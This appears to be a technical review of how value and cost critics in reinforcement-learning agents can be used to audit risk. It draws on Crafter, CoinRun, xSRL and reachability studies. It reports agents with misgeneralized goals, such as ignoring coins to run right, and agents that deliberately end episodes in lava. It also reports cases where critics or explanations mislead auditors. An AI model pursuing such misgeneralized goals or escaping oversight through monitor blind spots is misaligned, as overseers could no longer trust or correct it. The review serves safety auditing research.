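To test the attributions, the researchers edited the network's weights so that later layers no longer received a chosen feature. They then ran each edited agent on 10,000 levels and counted how many it failed by hitting each kind of obstacle.

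| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% |
| Blinded to buzzsaws | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% |
| Blinded to enemies moving left | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% |

The edit only partly blinded the agent to buzzsaws. When the researchers made them invisible, the original agent hit a buzzsaw in 32.20% of levels, so the edited network must have had other ways of detecting them. The result is still strong evidence that the feature detects buzzsaws and that the policy depends on it. It does not show that the policy uses the value estimate, because the edit removed the feature from layers that the policy and value outputs share.

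The method also depended on varied training. Two researchers rated features from agents trained on different numbers of levels. On average, they judged about 20% of features interpretable after training on 100 levels and 84% after training on 100,000. The ratings were subjective, and for one of the 100-level agents, one researcher judged 52.5% of features interpretable and the other 8.75%.

### Ranking edited scenes

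Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026), in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, took the second approach. They trained a PPO agent in Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. The player gathers materials, makes tools and fights creatures, and needs food, water and sleep. Each of 22 achievements earns a reward of 1 the first time the player completes it in an episode. Each of the player's nine health points adds 0.1 to the reward when gained and subtracts 0.1 when lost.

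The game stores each scene as a list of objects and quantities, so an experimenter can change one item and leave the rest alone. Naderi and colleagues collected scenes with some property, such as a diamond within reach, from 10,000 episodes. They edited each scene in several ways and used the game's rules to decide which version should be worth most. Then they ran the critic on every version and counted the scenes in which its values matched the expected order.

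For diamonds, they made four versions of each scene, keeping the diamond or replacing it with stone, and keeping or removing the iron pickaxe needed to mine it. The version with both diamond and pickaxe had to score higher than the other three. If the critic had only associated diamonds with reward, the pickaxe would have made little difference. They excluded scenes in which the agent had the materials to make another pickaxe.

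| What the critic had to rank highest | Scenes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond with an iron pickaxe | 3,483 | 95.6% |
| Iron with a stone pickaxe | 6,567 | 87.7% |
| A ripe plant over an unripe one | 1,883 | 99.3% |
| The benefit of nearby water when health and water are both low | 9,473 | 82.3% |
| The benefit of a nearby cow when health and food are both low | 9,692 | 83.2% |

Random values would pass the diamond and iron tests 25% of the time and the plant test half the time, so these are good results. But the tests use favourable moments. Every diamond scene, for instance, is the step just before the agent mined a diamond, so a critic could pass even if its values don't reflect that a distant diamond is reachable. The tests also check only how the values rank, not whether they are the right size.

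The water test comes closest to measuring danger. Naderi and colleagues set the agent's health to 2 or 9 and its water level to 0 or 9, then calculated how much the critic's value estimate fell when they replaced all visible water with grass. Water should matter most to an agent that is both thirsty and close to death. In 98.5% of scenes at low health, the estimate fell more when the agent was thirsty than when it was not. The effect of health was less consistent, with the estimate for a thirsty agent falling more at low health than at full health in 85.6% of scenes.

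None of the tests added or removed a zombie, a skeleton or lava, so the success rates show that the critic responds to opportunities and needs, but not how it responds to threats. One could test threats the same way, by placing a zombie beside the agent, varying the agent's health and checking whether the value falls most when health is lowest.

Such a test would have to account for the agent's inventory, which strongly affected the value estimate. The estimate started high in each episode and fell towards zero as the agent collected its achievements. Since the agent had no memory, Naderi and colleagues suspected that the critic was using the inventory to estimate how much reward was left. They swapped inventories between early and late scenes from the same episode. In 89.1% of pairs, the late inventory lowered the value of both scenes. Even a scene with stone to mine typically scored lower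 when the agent had the pickaxe needed to mine it. An auditor who gave the agent a sword and saw the value drop could wrongly conclude that the sword had made the situation more dangerous.

### Why the agent walked into lava

Of the 10,000 episodes, 69.0% ended with the agent entering lava. Lava kills the player at once, but carried no penalty in this version of the game. Dying of thirst or in a fight carried a penalty of 0.1 for each health point lost on the way, or up to 0.9 from full health. Lava deaths were more common in episodes where the agent had already collected a diamond (78.0%) than in the rest (64.2%).

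Just before entering the lava, the agent had full health in 57.2% of cases, so it was often in no immediate danger of dying. But its food, water or energy was at 2 or below in 99.2% of cases, which meant it would soon start losing health. The value estimate was negative in 71.8% of these states.

The value after an episode ends is zero, so death is better than continuing from a state with negative value. An agent with every achievement and full health can earn more reward only by losing health and then regaining it, and discounting makes the later gain worth less than the earlier loss. At the agent's discount of 0.99, losing a health point and recovering it ten steps later is worth −0.1 + 0.1 × 0.99¹⁰, or about −0.01.

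PPO turns this into behaviour through the advantage, a measure of how much better an action turned out than the critic had forecast. PPO makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. For an action that ends the episode, the advantage is:

advantage = r + γ × 0 − V(s) = r − V(s)

Here r is the reward for the final step and V(s) is the critic's forecast just before it. Stepping into lava gives r = 0. If V(s) is 0.30, the advantage is −0.30 and training discourages the step. If V(s) is −0.05, the advantage is +0.05 and training encourages it.

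Naderi and colleagues then trained a new agent with a 2-point penalty for any death, which changes the advantage in the second case above to −1.95. The new agent stopped ending its episodes this way and became significantly better at the two hardest tasks, collecting a diamond and eating a ripe plant.

Researchers had described the underlying problem before. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) proved that an idealised agent seeks death if its rewards are negative and avoids it if they are positive. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) uses the term "termination bias" for the tendency to end an episode early to stop further negative rewards. *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward* (2023) points out that the usual value of zero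 after termination overrates endings when rewards are negative, even if the ending is a failure.

The Crafter evidence fits this account but does not show how much of the behaviour it explains. The estimate hovers near zero for much of an episode, so the 71.8% needs to be compared with how often the estimate is negative in similar states where the agent stays out of the lava. Carelessness could also play a part, because training gives the agent hardly any reason to be careful when little reward is left and lava carries no penalty. The death penalty would correct both carelessness and deliberate exits, so its success doesn't distinguish the two. The agent was short of food, water or energy before almost every lava death, which is better evidence of a deliberate exit unless the agent was usually that short of them anyway.

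### What a low value can mean

Naderi and colleagues call states with negative values "depressed", but the number doesn't support anything so specific. A low value can mean that harm is coming or merely that no reward is left. These three invented Crafter situations all have a value of zero, ignoring discounting:

| Situation | Expected points from achievements | Expected points from health | Value |
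|---|---|---|---|
| Everything collected, no threat nearby | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Even chance of a diamond, and five health points likely to be lost | +0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| One step from certain death in lava, everything collected | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Separate value heads for achievements and health would distinguish the second situation from the other two, but not the first from the third, because the reward function assigns no penalty for lava. Distinguishing those two would require a cost signal that counts deaths, whether or not the agent's reward does.

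Editing the scene can resolve some of this ambiguity. If deleting a zombie raises the value, the zombie was part of the reason it was low. Deleting lava could mislead an auditor, though. When the agent's expected return is negative, an accurate critic may assign a higher value to a scene with lava nearby than to one without it, because dying in the lava would prevent further losses. An auditor looking for objects that lower the value would then miss lava, even though it kills the agent most often.

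Naderi and colleagues themselves regard a single number as probably too restrictive and suggest a value with several components.

### How well critics fit the true values

All these probes show what a critic outputs, which may be far from the reward the agent will receive. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*, measured this gap for agents learning to control simulated walking and hopping bodies with PPO and a related algorithm. On states held out of training, the critics closely matched their training targets but were off from the true values by about 50%. The algorithms built those targets partly from the critic's own earlier forecasts, so a critic could match them well and still be wrong.

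This did not stop the agents from learning. PPO uses the critic only as a baseline to make its updates less noisy, and a rough baseline is much better than none. Agents trained without one earned just over a tenth as much reward.

In *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) later identified a more specific error, which they call value flattening. They trained language models to solve mathematics problems and estimated the true value at many points in each answer by having the model finish it repeatedly from there. The chance of success often rose or fell sharply within a few words, while the critic's estimate barely changed. The same error appeared in FrozenLake, a maze with holes in the ice, where the true value of a square is the chance of reaching the goal from it. As they enlarged the maze without changing the training settings, the critic's values across the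 maze became smoother and less accurate.

They trace part of the problem to the targets. If reward comes only at the end and there is no discount, every step in an episode gets the same target, the final outcome R. For an episode of T steps with forecasts v₁, …, v_T and average v̄, the critic's error splits in two:

(1/T) Σ (vₜ − R)² = (v̄ − R)² + (1/T) Σ (vₜ − v̄)²

The second term grows with any variation in the forecasts, so training makes them more alike. Suppose an agent moves from a safe square to the edge of a hole, and its chance of success falls from 0.9 to 0.1. If it then falls in, both squares get a target of 0. Over enough episodes, the safe square would also get many targets of 1 and the two forecasts would separate, but a critic with limited training may never learn the difference. This is a serious weakness for an audit, because the sharp drop at the edge of the hole is what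 would reveal the danger.

*Privy to the Foil* (2026) reports a similar weakness in language models. An ordinary PPO critic's error, measured against 256 continuations sampled from each point, generally grew as the answer went on. At the last point measured, its mean squared error was about 0.15, compared with 0.05 for an improved critic. Training a critic on only a few widely spaced points in each answer reduced its error by 11% to 36%, depending on the point.

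### Whether the policy shares the critic's assessment

PPO uses its critic only during training, so the finished policy may not respond to the same dangers as the critic.

In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018) blurred one small patch of the screen at a time and measured how much the policy and the value each changed. The regions that mattered most to the policy were generally very different from those that mattered to the value, even though one network produced both. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, the policy came to depend on the ball and paddle, while the value came to depend on the corner where the agent could tunnel through the wall.

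They also examined partly trained Ms. Pac-Man agents that kept running into ghosts, and found that their policies did not track the ghosts at all. As with the Crafter lava, being caught carried a reward of zero.

Giving the policy and critic separate networks lets them specialise further. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) compared shared and separate networks in PPO agents trained on Procgen, a set of games that includes a version of CoinRun. Compared with the shared network, the separate critic network held 35% more information about which training level the agent was in, and the separate policy network held 20% less. Both held more information about future reward than the shared network, by 41% and 37% respectively. So a policy's network can contain much of the information needed to predict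 reward, though this doesn't show that the policy uses it.

CoinRun provides the clearest case of a policy acting against its critic. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, then moved it to random places. The agents still avoided obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated this result.

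Langosco and colleagues then checked the critic on 950 images. Its value estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. The agent from the 2020 attribution work also ignored relocated coins, even though coins had seemed to raise its value estimate on ordinary levels. So an attribution that looks right under training conditions may not predict what the agent will do under different conditions.

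The policy and the critic had each learned a different wrong goal. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall passable, the critic's values were highest just before it. The agent kept moving right and passed through the wall all 114 times it reached it, whereas a policy that agreed with the critic would have stopped there or come back. The policy had apparently learned to move right, while the critic had learned to value being at the wall. No training level had a passable wall, so the two may have agreed closely on ordinary levels. The experiment concerned a goal rather than a hazard. To test hazards the same way, one would look for places where the critic's value drops but the agent enters anyway.

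A similar gap appears in language models acting as agents, which usually have no critic when in use. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) fitted a simple linear readout to the internal activations of three models to predict which action was best. In a small maze, the readout picked the right move while the model picked a wrong one in 34.2% to 58.3% of states. The reverse happened in at most 1.8%. The imbalance arises partly because they trained the readout on correct answers, while the models had no such training. Still, the activations contained enough information to identify the better move. Shifting them in the direction that the readout associated with a better move had a small and inconsistent effect on the models' choices.

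## A risk critic fitted to an agent after training

If a trained agent has no separate estimate of harm, an auditor can fit one to its recorded behaviour. Shefin, Rahman and colleagues (2025) do this in *xSRL* for simulated agents that navigate around walls and obstacles to reach a goal. They train a task critic to predict future reward and a risk critic to predict future collisions, then label a graph of the agent's typical situations and actions with both values.

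The risk critic is an ordinary cost critic for the agent's current policy. It needs only recorded states, actions and costs, so it works even if the auditor can't look inside the policy. The paper's training formula omits the cost from the target. This is presumably a misprint, because a critic trained that way could reach zero error by outputting zero for every state.

### Building the graph

An agent can pass through thousands of distinct states, too many to show to a person. The graph condenses them using a method that the same research group published earlier in *CAPS* (McCalmon, Le and colleagues, 2022).

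CAPS records up to 500 steps of behaviour, including the state, the action and the agent's own value estimate at each step. To group similar steps, it scatters artificial points evenly among the recorded ones and trains a decision tree to tell them apart. Regions that contain mostly recorded points become groups. Cutting the tree off at different depths gives more or fewer groups, and CAPS picks the depth that minimises this sum:

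error in value + mixture of actions + α × number of groups

The error in value is the squared gap between a group's average value and the value implied by the groups the agent moves to next. The mixture of actions is lowest when the agent does the same thing throughout a group. The constant α penalises large graphs. Each group becomes a node in the graph, labelled with phrases the user supplies, such as "car on the right". Arrows between nodes show the agent's actions and how likely each transition is.

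Shefin and colleagues add the critics' values. For a group B that contains n states, the risk of action a is the average over those states:

Q_risk(B, a) = (1/n) Σ Q_risk(s, a)

Averaging risk over a group of states can hide a dangerous one. If nine states in a group have a risk of 0.02 and the tenth has a risk of 0.9, the node shows about 0.11. CAPS groups steps by state, action and task value but not by risk, so a group could easily contain states with very different risks. Showing the highest risk in each group beside the average would help.

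Some agents have one policy for the task and another for safety. For these agents, the graph also labels each arrow as a "task decision" or a "safety decision", depending on which policy made most of the choices in that group.

### How closely the graph matched the agent

The main tests used an agent trained by soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm. Shefin and colleagues ran it normally and under attack, with some of its actions replaced by harmful ones. They then tried three protected agents. Two combined the SAC agent with a separate safety policy that takes over when risk is high. The safety policy came from *Recovery RL* in one and from AdvEx-RL in the other. Rahman, Liu and Alqahtani introduced AdvEx-RL in *Adversarial Behavior Exclusion for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023). It first trains a policy to cause as many violations as possible, then trains a safety policy to behave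 as differently from the first as it can. The third agent used SQRL, the method from *Learning to be Safe*, which trains one policy on task and safety together.

The table shows how well the graphs matched each agent over about 2,000 steps, averaged over five graphs. The errors are normalised by dividing the typical error by a measure of the scale of the values.

| Agent | Error in risk value | Error in task value | Actions matched | Choice of policy matched |
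|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 44.5% | 30.4% | 63.4% | – |
| SAC under attack | 43.1% | 39.2% | 42.8% | – |
| AdvEx-RL | 33.2% | 32.6% | 34.3% | 59.2% |
| Recovery RL | 48.4% | 27.4% | 31.7% | 94.7% |
| SQRL | 62.8% | 25.6% | 32.4% | – |

The risk value had a larger error than the task value for every agent. The paper's introduction gives the error in risk estimation as less than 33.5%, even under attack, but only AdvEx-RL meets that figure. The average risk error over the five rows is 46.4%.

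These errors also don't seem to measure whether the risk critic is right. Shefin and colleagues compare the values in the explanation with "those from the agent's policy", which apparently means the critics' values for individual states, and not with how often the agent collided. A critic that was badly wrong about collisions could therefore still produce small errors, as long as averaging over groups changed its values little.

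The 94.7% for Recovery RL is less impressive than it looks, because its task policy took most of the actions and a graph that labelled every arrow "task decision" would also have scored well. The error in the risk value barely changed when SAC was attacked, but the researchers built a new graph from the attacked agent's behaviour, so the result doesn't show whether an estimate fitted under normal conditions would stay accurate under attack.

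### What people learned from the risk values

Shefin and colleagues tested the explanations on 270 people. Each person saw one of three explanations for one of the three protected agents, which put 30 people in each of nine conditions. The explanations were the critics' values at the moments of highest risk, the CAPS graph without the critics' values, and the graph with them. Everyone answered the same three questions about an unprotected agent under attack and about a protected one: what the agent would probably do in a high-risk state, why, and whether it would reach the goal safely.

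| Explanation | Correct answers, unsafe agents | Correct answers, safe agents |
|---|---|---|
| Values alone | 48.1% | 68.9% |
| Graph alone | 60.4% | 73.7% |
| Graph with values | 60.4% | 77.4% |

Adding the values to the graph made no difference for unsafe agents, the ones an auditor most needs to understand. For safe agents it raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points, or ten more correct answers out of 270, which could easily be chance. Shefin and colleagues conclude that the results confirm the advantage of combining graph and values, but the evidence is weak.

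The values did worst on their own. This may be partly because they covered only a few risky moments, while the graph covered the whole episode, including how it ended. A risk of 0.4 is hard to interpret without knowing what is usual for the agent, what it is likely to do next or how its risky moments tend to turn out.

An independent experiment also found that people struggle with raw forecasts. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, asked 100 people which of four goals a Ms. Pac-Man agent was pursuing. People who saw the rewards that the agent expected at each of the next 40 steps were right 34.9% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. With videos of the agent in a similar situation, people were right 53.0% of the time. The forecasts helped mainly with one goal, losing a life as fast as possible, which people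 identified 50.5% of the time. It was the only goal with negative rewards, so people could identify it from the minus sign. For the other three, where people had to interpret the size and timing of the rewards, they did little better than chance. People's confidence was also a poor predictor of whether they were right.

*Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes risk with a category and a reason instead of a number. The method calculates the risk of every action from a known model of the environment, then sorts states into safe, critical, dangerous and unsafe. A small decision tree explains the category using features such as the distance to an obstacle. If someone asks why an action is forbidden, the method lists the most likely chains of events that lead from it to a violation. In a three-lane driving task, the method reduced a table of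 232,216 entries to a tree with 57 nodes, plus further trees averaging about 45 nodes that explain which actions are allowed.

Rieder and colleagues leave a user study to future work, so it isn't known whether people understand these trees better than numbers. The method also needs a model of the environment. Its risk values assume the safest possible behaviour after the action being assessed, so they leave out any risk from the agent's own later recklessness, which a fitted critic would include.

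### Picking the safer agent

At the end of the xSRL study, participants had to choose the safer of two agents. Both were under the same attack, but only one was protected. The table shows how many of the 30 people in each condition chose correctly.

| Protected agent | Values alone | Graph alone | Graph with values |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvEx-RL | 12 | 25 | 21 |
| Recovery RL | 28 | 27 | 27 |
| SQRL | 23 | 24 | 25 |
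| Total out of 90 | 63 | 76 | 73 |

The high scores are not good evidence that the explanations helped. Before answering, everyone had watched videos in which the unprotected agent failed under attack and the protected one succeeded, so people could have chosen correctly from the videos alone. No group saw the videos without an explanation for comparison.

The low score for AdvEx-RL is more informative. AdvEx-RL was the safest agent in the researchers' own tests, yet most people who saw only the critics' values picked the unprotected agent. With 30 people, 12 correct answers could be guesswork, but the gap between 12 and 28 is too large to dismiss. The score may be low because the values came from each agent's riskiest moments. A safe agent can have alarming moments too, and a person who sees only those can't tell that they are rare or that the agent usually recovers.

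Higher confidence did not go with higher accuracy here either. For AdvEx-RL with values alone, 53% of the reported confidence ratings were high, compared with 45% for Recovery RL with the graph alone, where 27 of 30 people were right.

### Whether separate safety policies are easier to explain

Shefin and colleagues recommend training a separate policy for safety, partly because they think it makes an agent easier to explain. Rahman and colleagues argued in 2023 that when one policy pursues both goals, people can't tell which goal caused an action, whereas with two policies they can see which one was in control. They showed graphs of an AdvEx-RL agent to 41 people, who were good at predicting its actions but much worse at explaining why it escaped danger. The study did not compare this agent with a jointly trained one.

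One figure in the xSRL study is wrong. The paper reports 40.2% correct answers for Recovery RL with the graph alone, but thirty people answering three questions each give 90 answers, and no whole number out of 90 comes to 40.2%. The graph's overall score of 73.7% implies that the correct figure is 67.8%, or 61 out of 90.

With that correction, people answered 78.5% of questions correctly for AdvEx-RL, 71.9% for Recovery RL and 69.6% for SQRL, averaged over all three explanations. The difference between Recovery RL and SQRL is six answers out of 270. With the graph alone, people did better on SQRL (73.3%) than on Recovery RL. These results support the claim that AdvEx-RL's agent was easier to understand, but not that separate safety policies are easier to explain in general.

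The errors in the risk value fit the general claim somewhat better, since SQRL had the highest error. But SQRL was the only jointly trained agent, and Recovery RL had a higher error than the SAC agent with no safety policy. The differences could come from other features of the three methods.

A separate safety policy lets an auditor record exactly when it took over, but that record doesn't establish why the agent acted. A task policy can learn to avoid obstacles because collisions end the episode and reduce its reward, and its swerves would still appear in the graph as "task decisions".

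### An outsider's forecast and the agent's own

The main objection to a fitted critic is that it describes what happens to the agent rather than what the agent expects. Suppose two cars drive identically and crash equally often, but only one has an internal forecast of crashes and accepts the risk. A critic fitted to either car would give the same numbers, because their recorded behaviour is the same.

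Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) argue in *What Did You Think Would Happen?* that an agent's expectations cannot in general be recovered after training. In their example, an agent can go up or down, and the best route in each direction ends with a reward of 2. The starting state is therefore worth 2 whichever way the agent expects to go, so the expected route cannot be worked out from that value alone.

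Their solution is to record the expectations during training in what they call a belief map, H. For each state and action, H holds the discounted number of times that the agent expects to visit every state and take every action afterwards. Whenever the agent updates its Q-value, it updates H in the same way:

H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α [1(s, a) + γ H(s′, a*) − H(s, a)]

Here α is the learning rate, 1(s, a) adds one visit to the current state and action, and a* is the next action with the highest Q-value. Multiplying each expected visit by its reward and summing gives exactly the agent's Q-value if the agent stores its values in a table and the Q-values and expected visits both start at zero. With neural networks the match is only approximate. An auditor could read the expected visits to collision states as the agent's forecast of collisions, even if the agent never had a cost signal.

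A critic's forecast can differ from the agent's own. Yau and colleagues trained a blackjack agent on a small, fixed set of recorded games. The agent overestimated its chance of going bust if it took another card, so it stopped too early. A critic fitted to enough of this agent's games would give the true chance of going bust, but would miss the overestimate that explains the agent's caution. In a pole-balancing task, the environment was fully predictable, but the agent saw only rounded values of its position and speed, so its own forecast was much less certain than a simulation of what would happen.

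The impossibility proof shows that a Q-value doesn't determine the future the agent expects, but it doesn't cover methods that examine the network's internal activations or change the scene and observe the response. Such methods might still recover some of what an agent expects after training.

An auditor may not need to know what the agent expects. To decide whether a delivery robot is safe enough for a warehouse, the auditor only needs to know how often the robot will hit someone and in which situations. An accurate fitted critic would provide this for any agent, including one that makes no forecasts of its own.

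The agent's own forecast matters more when someone has to fix the robot. If the robot doesn't foresee collisions, it may need better sensors or more varied training, but if it foresees them and carries on, a larger penalty is more likely to help. The difference also matters in a new building, where the old collision record may no longer apply. A robot that recognises people as hazards might slow down for them, while one that had only learned a safe route through the old warehouse might not.

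A fitted critic can also become part of the agent. Shefin and colleagues use theirs to decide when a safety policy takes over, as in *Recovery RL*, so the estimate affects the combined system's behaviour even though the original policy never used it. But the critic learned its values from the unprotected agent, so it overstates the risk wherever the safety policy would step in. To measure the protected agent's risk, an auditor would have to fit a new critic to its behaviour.

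## Cost critics compared with a known set of safe states

For most agents, nobody knows the true risk of each state, so a critic's error is hard to measure. In a few simple control problems, though, mathematicians can work out exactly which states allow the agent to avoid failure. In *Safe Autonomous Racing via Approximate Reachability on Ego-vision*, Chen, Francis and colleagues used two such problems to compare three ways of training a safety critic.

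### Two problems with exact answers

The easier problem is the double integrator, a particle that moves along a line. The agent sets its acceleration, between −1 and 1, and must keep its position between −1 and 1. Suppose the particle is moving at speed v towards an edge at distance d, and brakes as hard as it can, with deceleration u. It stops after a time v/u. Its average speed over that time is v/2, so it travels v²/(2u) before stopping. It can stay inside only if:

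v²/(2u) ≤ d

Here u is 1. From the centre, a particle moving at 1.4 needs a distance of 0.98 to stop, so it can stop just before the edge. At 1.6 it needs 1.28 and will cross the edge whatever the agent does.

The table shows calculations for five states. Its last two columns give the values that a perfect critic would learn under two of the training rules described below. The failure score uses ten steps per unit of time and a discount of 0.9.

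| Position and speed | Stopping distance | Distance ahead | Smallest future margin | Failure score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre, speed 1.0 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Centre, speed 1.4 | 0.98 | 1.0 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Centre, speed 1.6 | 1.28 | 1.0 | −0.28 | 0.39 |
| 0.1 from the edge, moving towards it at 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.1 | −0.025 | 0.73 |
| 0.1 from the edge, moving away at 1.0 | 0.50 | 1.9 | 0.10 | 0 |

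The last two particles are equally close to an edge, but only one is in danger. A critic that had learned to measure only distance from the edge would give both the same score.

The harder problem is Dubins' car, which drives at a constant speed and controls only how sharply it turns. Its task is to reach a circle, so the critic has to identify states from which the car can reach a goal, rather than states from which it can avoid harm. The known set of good states presumably depends on a time limit, since without one the car could reach the circle from anywhere.

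The best possible controller is also known for both problems. Chen and colleagues collected data with a random policy and trained every critic to estimate what would happen under that controller. A correct critic would therefore identify the states where failure is avoidable, but would not predict whether a particular agent avoids it.

### Three ways to train the critic

SQRL, Srinivasan and colleagues' method, uses the backup for episodes that end at the first violation, so a failure certain to happen in k steps scores γ^k. The two test problems are deterministic, so every safe state should score exactly 0 and every doomed state more than 0.

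The full method also controls where the data come from. The agent first practises where failures are tolerable and picks actions that score just below the risk threshold, so that the critic trains on many cases near the boundary. The comparison tested only the update rule.

Bharadhwaj and colleagues' conservative safety critic adds a term that pushes some of the estimates up:

loss = ½ (Q_C(s, a) − target)² − α [mean Q_C over the policy's actions − mean Q_C over recorded actions]

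Reducing the loss during training raises the estimates for actions the policy would choose and lowers them for actions in the data. These effects cancel if the policy would choose the recorded actions anyway. Otherwise, the policy's less familiar actions get higher danger estimates than the evidence supports. The constant α sets the strength of the effect, and at α = 0 the rule is the same as SQRL's.

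This method guarantees an overestimate only on average over the policy's actions. Suppose a policy chooses with equal probability between two actions with true risks of 0.1 and 0.5. Estimates of 0.4 and 0.3 count as conservative because their average, 0.35, is above the true average of 0.3. But they understate the risk of the second action and make it look safer than the first, when it is actually more dangerous.

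The third rule comes from Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a branch of control theory that calculates which states a system can reach or avoid. It needs a margin l(s), such as the distance to the nearest edge, which is positive inside the allowed region and negative outside. The critic, written Q_S, estimates the smallest margin that the agent will ever have, so higher values are safer. Its target is:

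target = (1 − γ) l(s) + γ min{l(s), Q_S(s′, a′)}

Taking the minimum carries the smallest margin on a path back to earlier states. If the margin is 0.4 now but the estimate at the next step is 0.1, the current estimate becomes 0.1. Margins are not summed the way costs are, so passing near an edge twice is no worse than passing near it once.

Here the discount serves a different purpose, which is to give the equation a single solution. Suppose the particle is at rest with a margin of 0.4. With γ = 1, the target is min{0.4, Q_S}, and any estimate of 0.4 or less satisfies it, even −5, so training would never correct a critic that started too low. With γ = 0.9, only 0.4 satisfies the equation. Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* that, in general, the undiscounted update is not a contraction, so repeating it need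 not bring different starting estimates together.

Discounting mixes the present margin into the estimate, which can make a doomed state look safe. For the particle at the centre with speed 1.6, the smallest future margin is −0.28. The discounted rule gives −0.21 at γ = 0.99 but +0.26 at γ = 0.9. *λ-Reachability* (2026) explains that the discounted value matches the original one only as γ approaches 1. In their larger experiments, Chen and colleagues raised γ from 0.85 to 1 during training.

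*Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by discounting each future margin first and then taking the smallest. Multiplying a margin by a positive number cannot change its sign, so the doomed particle scores −0.06 even at γ = 0.9. With an unlimited horizon, however, every safe state scores 0, because discounting shrinks distant margins toward 0. The sign is exact in theory, but a learned version would have little room for error.

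### How well the critics ranked the states

The reachability critic's AUROC was close to 1 on both problems and varied very little over five training runs. SQRL did reasonably well on the double integrator but not on Dubins' car. The conservative critic did consistently worse than SQRL.

The reachability critic had an important advantage, though, because it received a distance at every step, while the other two received only a signal of whether the agent had failed. The experiment therefore can't separate the benefit of the update rule from the benefit of the richer signal. One could separate them by giving an ordinary cost critic a cost that rises as the particle nears an edge.

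Chen and colleagues acknowledge the difference and argue that distances may be the more practical signal, since many cars already measure them and crashing a car to train it is undesirable. This is a good argument for cars, but it doesn't help with harms that have no obvious distance to measure, such as an offensive sentence.

The conservative critic's poor result is also hard to interpret. Chen and colleagues tried four values of α, from 0.01 to 5, and the smallest worked best. Bharadhwaj and colleagues had used 0.5 in their own experiments. The critic seemed to do better the less the rule inflated its estimates, which counts against conservatism. But it used a discount of 0.99, while SQRL used 0.9, and a critic with a higher discount takes longer to learn. This could account for some of the gap between the two.

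All three rules were also tested under easier conditions than they would face in practice, because the next action in each target came from the known best controller. No such controller was available for the racing track, so Chen and colleagues trained a safety policy alongside the critic. While that policy was still imperfect, the critic's targets underestimated how safe states were.

Rao and colleagues instead calculate the safety value of the policy the agent is learning. This value is more useful for auditing a particular agent, but it can't be checked against the exact solutions in Chen and colleagues' test because those solutions describe the best controller.

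### Why zero did not work as a cut-off

SQRL's results depended heavily on the cut-off used to sort its states by score, although in theory an auditor could use 0. Chen and colleagues therefore reported AUROC, which needs no cut-off. The critic's scores were informative as a ranking, at least on the double integrator, but not as absolute values.

Much of this is probably due to a jump in the true failure score, which rises from 0 to more than 0.2 as the particle's speed at the centre passes about 1.41. A neural network tends to smooth out a jump like this and give small positive scores to safe states nearby. With a cut-off of zero, overestimating a safe state's score by even 0.001 marks it as unsafe. A small positive cut-off would fix that, but the right value depends on how large the errors are, and an auditor can't measure them without a set of states already known to be safe or unsafe.

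A lower discount factor also makes the jump smaller. At SQRL's default of 0.7, the jump in this example would be less than 0.01, which a network could easily fail to learn. This may be why Chen and colleagues got better results from SQRL with a discount factor of 0.9.

The reachability value has no jump, and at the centre it falls smoothly from 0.50 at speed 1.0 to 0.02 at speed 1.4 and −0.28 at speed 1.6. If the critic were wrong by 0.02 in either direction, it would misjudge only speeds between about 1.40 and 1.43. In Chen and colleagues' plots, the learned zero line almost coincided with the true one. The critic had not learned the correct values outside the safe set, because episodes ended at failure and provided no data there. An auditor could trust the sign of a negative reading but should not assume that a state at −0.3 is worse than one at −0.1.

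Srinivasan and colleagues tune the cut-off and the discount for each task during the practice phase, because trying out cut-offs on the real task would be unsafe. In one of their experiments, an agent had to reach a goal on the far side of two lava pits, with random noise added to its movements. It could cross a narrow bridge between the pits or take a long way round. With a cut-off of 0.05 it went round, and with 0.2 it took the bridge. The agent clearly acted on the critic's estimate, but its route alone is as much evidence about the cut-off as about the critic.

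The filter reduced accidents. A simulated four-legged robot that was learning to walk faster fell in about 5% of cases with the critic and about three times as often without it. A filter may work well enough with imprecise cost estimates if someone has tuned its cut-off to match, but the tuned cut-off has no obvious meaning as a probability.

### How blanket caution flattens the cost map

Bharadhwaj and colleagues designed their critic to protect an agent while it explores, and the critic cut failures by up to 50% compared with earlier methods. The agent still failed quite often early in training, even when they set the permitted failure rate to zero, which they attribute to errors in the neural network.

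When the permitted rate is zero, their formula sets the cut-off at zero or below, so practically no action can pass and the agent falls back on the sampled action with the lowest score. Its failures must then come from ranking the actions wrongly or from situations where no sampled action was safe. Raising every score by the same amount would not have prevented either kind of failure.

Bethell and colleagues studied a different drawback of conservative training. Many agents improve their policy by following the slope of the cost estimate, which indicates how a small change in the action would change the predicted cost. Adding the same amount everywhere would not change the slope, but conservative training adds different amounts in different places. In the team's experiments, this blurred the map of estimated costs, so unfamiliar areas looked much like dangerous ones.

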